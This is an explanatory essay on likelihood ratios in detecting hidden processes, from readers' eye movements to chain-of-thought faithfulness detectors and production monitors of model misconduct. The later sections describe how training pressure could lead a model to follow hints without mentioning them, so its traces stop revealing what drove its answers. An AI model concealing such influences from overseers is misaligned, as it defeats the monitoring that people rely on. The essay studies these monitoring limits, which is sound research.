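odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

### An alarm for mind wandering

The four students who read *Sense and Sensibility* in Pittsburgh said their minds were wandering at 9.3% of the prompts. Suppose a program watches their eyes and raises an alarm when it detects mind wandering, with an invented hit rate of 70% and false-alarm rate of 30%. The likelihood ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. Over 1,000 moments, we would expect:

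| | Mind wandering | Attentive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 65 | 272 | 337 |
| No alarm | 28 | 635 | 663 |
| Total | 93 | 907 | 1,000 |

Of the 337 alarms, 65 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of mind wandering from 9% to 19%. If the students' minds wandered 40% of the time, the same alarm would raise the probability from 40% to 61%.

The program is right 70% of the time, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 91% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on cases with the process and on cases without it. It is 70% for this program and 50% for one that never raises an alarm. If a detector is equally accurate on both kinds of case, its likelihood ratio is its balanced accuracy divided by its error rate.

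### Reverse inference

People often forget the false-alarm rate. They learn that readers look longer at rare words, see someone look longer at a word, and conclude that the reader found it hard. Psychologists call this reverse inference. It goes wrong when the signal has other common causes, as most eye movements do. Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues (2026) note in *Through the Looking Glass*, a review of research comparing gaze with language models, that no single measure of eye movements uniquely identifies a cognitive process. Van der Sluis and van den Broek (2022) give an example in *Feedback beyond accuracy*. In the 1960s, Eckhard Hess and James Polt linked the eyes' responses first to interest and later to mental effort, so the same response could mean that a text is fascinating or difficult.

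The likelihood ratio also depends on which alternative we consider. A long fixation on "hydrangeas" is good evidence that the word is rare if the only alternative is a common word in clear print. If the alternative is a common word in faint print, the ratio may be close to 1, because faint print lengthens fixations too.

We calculate from Boppana and colleagues' results with DeepSeek-R1 that phrases marking backtracking or reconsideration were about 2.3 times as common per step in reasoning traces where their probe was less confident. If we pick one step at random from a trace and find such a phrase, the probability that the trace is one of the less confident ones rises from 59%, their share of all traces, to 76%. To estimate how likely the model was to be reconsidering its answer at that step, we would need a separate hit rate and false-alarm rate for reconsideration itself.

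### Detecting mind wandering and comprehension in individual readers

In *Do your eyes give you away?*, Steindorf and Rummel (2019) reviewed five studies, each with 4 to 29 readers, that compared eye movements before readers reported mind wandering with those before they reported normal reading. One study found fewer fixations when people's minds wandered, one found more, and three found no difference. In Steindorf and Rummel's own larger experiment, only longer reading times, more fixations and longer first fixations predicted mind wandering. The later meta-analysis by Mézière and colleagues found fewer fixations per word during mind wandering. Total fixations and fixations per word aren't identical measures, but anyone who used the number of fixations as a sign of mind wandering could easily change their judgement in the wrong direction.

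Detectors that combine many measures do somewhat better. Van der Sluis and van den Broek cite work by Robert Bixler and Sidney D'Mello, who predicted mind wandering with up to 72% accuracy, compared with 60% by chance. Their detectors also used the difficulty of the text.

Comprehension is harder to detect. Shubi, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Prediction of Reading Comprehension from Eye Movements*, used recordings of 360 adults who read *Guardian* articles and answered a multiple-choice question after each paragraph. Half of them read normally, without seeing the question first. The researchers trained models to predict from a person's eye movements whether they would answer correctly, and tested them on new readers, new texts or both. They also trained a language model on the text and question alone. These are the balanced accuracies for normal reading:

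| Information used | New text | New reader | Both new | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and question | 54.8% | 63.1% | 55.2% | 58.7% |
| Reading speed and average eye movements | 53.3% | 50.8% | 53.8% | 52.2% |
| Text, question and eye movements (best overall model) | 54.8% | 64.1% | 53.8% | 59.2% |

The two models that used the text did best with new readers, because they could learn from other people's answers which questions were hard. Eye movements added only half a percentage point overall. Readers got 18.8% of the questions wrong. If the models were equally accurate on right and wrong answers, predicting a wrong answer would raise the probability of one from 18.8% to 25.1% with eye movements and to 24.8% without them.

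Eye movements helped more for predicting which of the four answers someone would choose. On new texts, the language model without eye movements was right 25.3% of the time, which is about chance, and the best model with them was right 29.4% of the time. Eye movements therefore contain some information about what people understood, but far too little to assess a reader from one paragraph.

Newer work has done little to change this. *EyeBench* (Shubi, Reich and colleagues, 2025) set up a standard benchmark for such predictions, and *LEXIC* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a small model that combines fixations with word length and frequency. The model gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one with probability 0.529 for new texts and 0.554 for new readers, where 0.5 is chance. For the best published models on the benchmark, which use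 language models, this probability was between 0.56 and 0.63.

Other properties are easier to infer from eye movements. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports relatively high accuracy in telling whether someone is reading normally or looking for particular information. Van der Sluis and van den Broek asked 30 people to rate how comprehensible they found 18 news articles, and eye movements accounted for about half of the variance in the ratings. But they didn't test whether the readers had understood the articles, and people can find a text clear and still misunderstand it.

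### Finding the important steps in a trace

Readers of a reasoning trace face a similar problem if they want to know which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du and colleagues used resampling to find the consequential steps, which made up 1.8% of the steps that Qwen3-1.7B wrote on mathematics problems with thinking mode off. They also tested whether language models could identify these steps from the text.

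The researchers first asked four language models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to act as judges and rate the importance of every step. They then trained the same models as critics on 80% of the data from five sets of problems and tested them on the rest.

The researchers scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and the area summarises precision as the judge or critic selects more steps. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the prevalence of consequential steps. Even a perfect judge would not score 1, because the researchers estimated each step's importance from a limited number of completions. To find a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, they used half the completions to predict the labels they got from the other half.

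The judges did better than chance, and the larger ones did better than the smaller ones, but even the best scored only about a ninth of the ceiling. Training helped considerably, mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer:

| | Incorrect answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics' area under the curve | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Critics' precision in their top 0.5% of steps | 0.55–0.60 | 0.08–0.16 |
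| Noise ceiling | 0.61–0.62 | 0.72 |

We can turn the precision figures into likelihood ratios. Suppose 200 of 10,000 steps are consequential, and a critic selects the 50 it ranks highest. When the answers are incorrect, 28–30 of the 50 are consequential, which gives a hit rate of about 14–15%, a false-alarm rate of about 0.2%, and a likelihood ratio of roughly 60–74. When the answers are correct, only 4–8 of the 50 are consequential, and the ratio is 4–9. The critic's selection is therefore much stronger evidence that a step is consequential when the answer is incorrect, although the critic still misses about 85% of the consequential steps.

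Part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in an incorrect response is often the one where the model states its final answer, which a critic can recognise without following the reasoning. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to spot than the step that leads to a solution. The likelihood ratios are also hard to apply in practice, because someone reading a trace to check an answer doesn't yet know whether the answer is right, and so doesn't know which ratio to use.

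Du and colleagues conclude that the text only partly reveals which steps matter. Their finding that the largest critic did little better than the smallest supports this conclusion. The conclusion also makes sense because they measure a step's importance against what the model would usually write next, and a reader who sees only one trace doesn't know that. More training data might still improve the critics.

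### Attention patterns and correct code

In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention weights show when a model is about to make a mistake. They removed short pieces from Java code and had three StarCoder2 models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, fill them in. They treated each head's attention weights as an image, used a vision model to summarise it, and grouped similar images for each head. A classifier then predicted from these groups whether the completion was correct.

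Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 55–60% of the time for variable names, text strings and true-or-false values. It did best, at just over 70%, when the largest model had to predict the end of a line. If the classifier was equally accurate on correct and incorrect completions, the likelihood ratios range from about 1.2 to 2.3.

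These figures show that attention patterns contain some information about correctness, but some code is harder to complete, and the patterns may reflect that difficulty. A classifier given only the code would show how much the patterns add, as the text-only model did for reading comprehension.

Katzy and colleagues also removed selected heads by setting their output to zero. On end-of-line predictions, removing a few of the heads that mattered most to the classifier produced a net gain of up to 271 correct answers in 2,000 cases. Removing several hundred made every correct answer wrong, so at least some of these heads affect the output. But removing heads could improve accuracy whether their patterns had indicated a correct or an incorrect completion, so a head that helps predict success doesn't necessarily cause it.

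### A second witness

A second source of evidence can help when a signal has several possible causes. If the two sources' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ratios of 3 and 4 give a combined ratio of 12. A second source that only repeats the first leaves the ratio unchanged.

Reading researchers can record EEG and eye movements together and line up the brain's response with the start of each fixation. If someone looks for a long time at a word that doesn't fit the sentence, but the usual negative voltage about 400 milliseconds after the fixation starts is missing, the reader is more likely to be daydreaming than struggling with the word. The two records are fairly independent because eye tracking measures where the eyes point and EEG measures voltages at the scalp. They are still difficult to combine, because eye movements produce voltages that the EEG also picks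 up, and the brain's response to one word overlaps with its response to the next.

A language model's internal state is the obvious second source of evidence, but it isn't always independent of the text. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect reasoning steps, and the probes did no better than a classifier given only the words. Two methods from 2026 are meant to extract more information from the internal state by tracking it through the trace.

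### Comparing a trace with the internal state

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, published their detector in May. It works in four steps:

1. For each sentence, select the tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
2. Trace which internal features contributed to the model's predictions at those tokens, and summarise the result as a vector.
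3. Make a second vector for the sentence by averaging the model's activations at one middle layer.
4. Connect the vectors of each kind into a graph of the whole trace and measure how much the two graphs differ. A large difference counts as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The researchers tested the detector on four sets of questions whose traces human annotators had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. It was right 69% of the time on logic questions and 77–78% on the other three sets. Its average was 76%, compared with 64% for a language model that judged the text. On the F1 score, which is more informative when one group is larger than the other, the detector beat the best earlier results by only 1.4–4.2 points.

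The comparison is indirect, because the vectors that represent the written text also come from the model's activations. The method therefore compares two summaries of the internal state. The labels have a similar weakness, because annotators can tell when an argument doesn't support its conclusion, but not whether the model used the argument. If a model reached an answer internally and then wrote a sound argument that played no part in reaching it, the annotators would probably label the trace faithful.

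Wang, He and colleagues published a different method in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (October 2026). They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an internal state makes the model more likely to write later. They compared faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question and found words that distinguished the two. For example, internal states in the faithful traces were closer to "text", "provided" and "assess". To detect faithfulness, a simple classifier then used how strongly these words appeared in each layer and each fifth of the trace.

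Its balanced accuracy averaged 75% with Qwen3-4B and 74% with Llama-3.1-8B across five sets of traces. The best alternative methods averaged 66% and 64%. It did best on BonaFide, reaching 85% with Qwen3 and 88% with Llama. BonaFide contains 1,016 traces in which models had followed a misleading hint.

On BonaFide, a trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint. This is better evidence than an annotator's impression, because the hint was in the prompt and the answer followed it. But the label depends on the text of the trace, so the classifier may only be detecting that the trace mentions the hint. A capable language model could check for that mention by reading the trace. The judges that Wang and colleagues used for comparison were small models that did little better than chance, so the result doesn't show that internal states are necessary.

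A more serious problem is that most of the traces came from other models. The researchers fed each finished trace to Qwen3 or Llama and recorded the activations as that model processed it. If GPT-4o-mini wrote the trace, Qwen3's activations can only show how Qwen3 represents the text, not how GPT-4o-mini reached its answer. The detector's success on such traces suggests that it relies at least partly on properties of the writing, so it extracts more information from the text rather than supplying independent evidence of how the answer was produced. Testing it only on traces that Qwen3 wrote would show more clearly whether the activations provide such evidence.

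In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The base rate helps explain why reliability has to be so high. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious misconduct by a model, and a monitor has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures are invented, but their likelihood ratio of 90 is higher than any in this section. In a million sessions, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. The monitor could still be useful for choosing which sessions to examine more closely.

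### New tasks, models and training

A change of setting can affect the base rate, the likelihood ratio or both. If only the base rate changes and we know its new value, we can still use the same ratio. A change in the ratio is harder to notice. Readers look longer at rare words but people searching for a word do not, so a ratio measured on readers would be wrong for searchers.

Katzy and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for each kind of code completion, and the informative heads varied by kind. Shen and colleagues trained their detector on one set of questions and tested it on the others. It kept most of its performance between some sets, but when it was trained or tested on algebra problems, its F1 score was usually less than half its score when trained and tested on the same set.

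Wang and colleagues report that their classifier kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy on a new set of questions. This percentage understates the loss, because guessing scores 50%. If balanced accuracy falls from 72% to 64%, the classifier keeps 89% of its score but loses more than a third of its advantage over guessing. When they trained the classifier on Llama's internal states and applied it to Qwen3's, it kept 81–89%, which is a balanced accuracy of only about 56–60%.

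Training can also change the link within the same model, especially if developers reward or penalise what the model writes in its trace. Suppose a model mentions a hint in 70% of the traces where the hint changed its answer and in 10% of those where it didn't. A trace that doesn't mention the hint then has a likelihood ratio of 30/90, or one third, so it is some evidence that the hint had no effect. If developers penalise mentions of hints, the model may learn to follow hints without mentioning them. If it then mentions the hint in only 10% of traces in both cases, the ratio is 90/90, and the absence of a mention is no longer evidence about whether the hint changed the answer.

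Rewarding traces that look careful could cause the opposite problem, because the model may write "let me double-check" more often without checking more often. The false-alarm rate would then rise, and the phrase would be weaker evidence of checking. In both cases the traces might look better after training, so researchers would have to measure the hit and false-alarm rates again with a test that doesn't depend on how the traces read.
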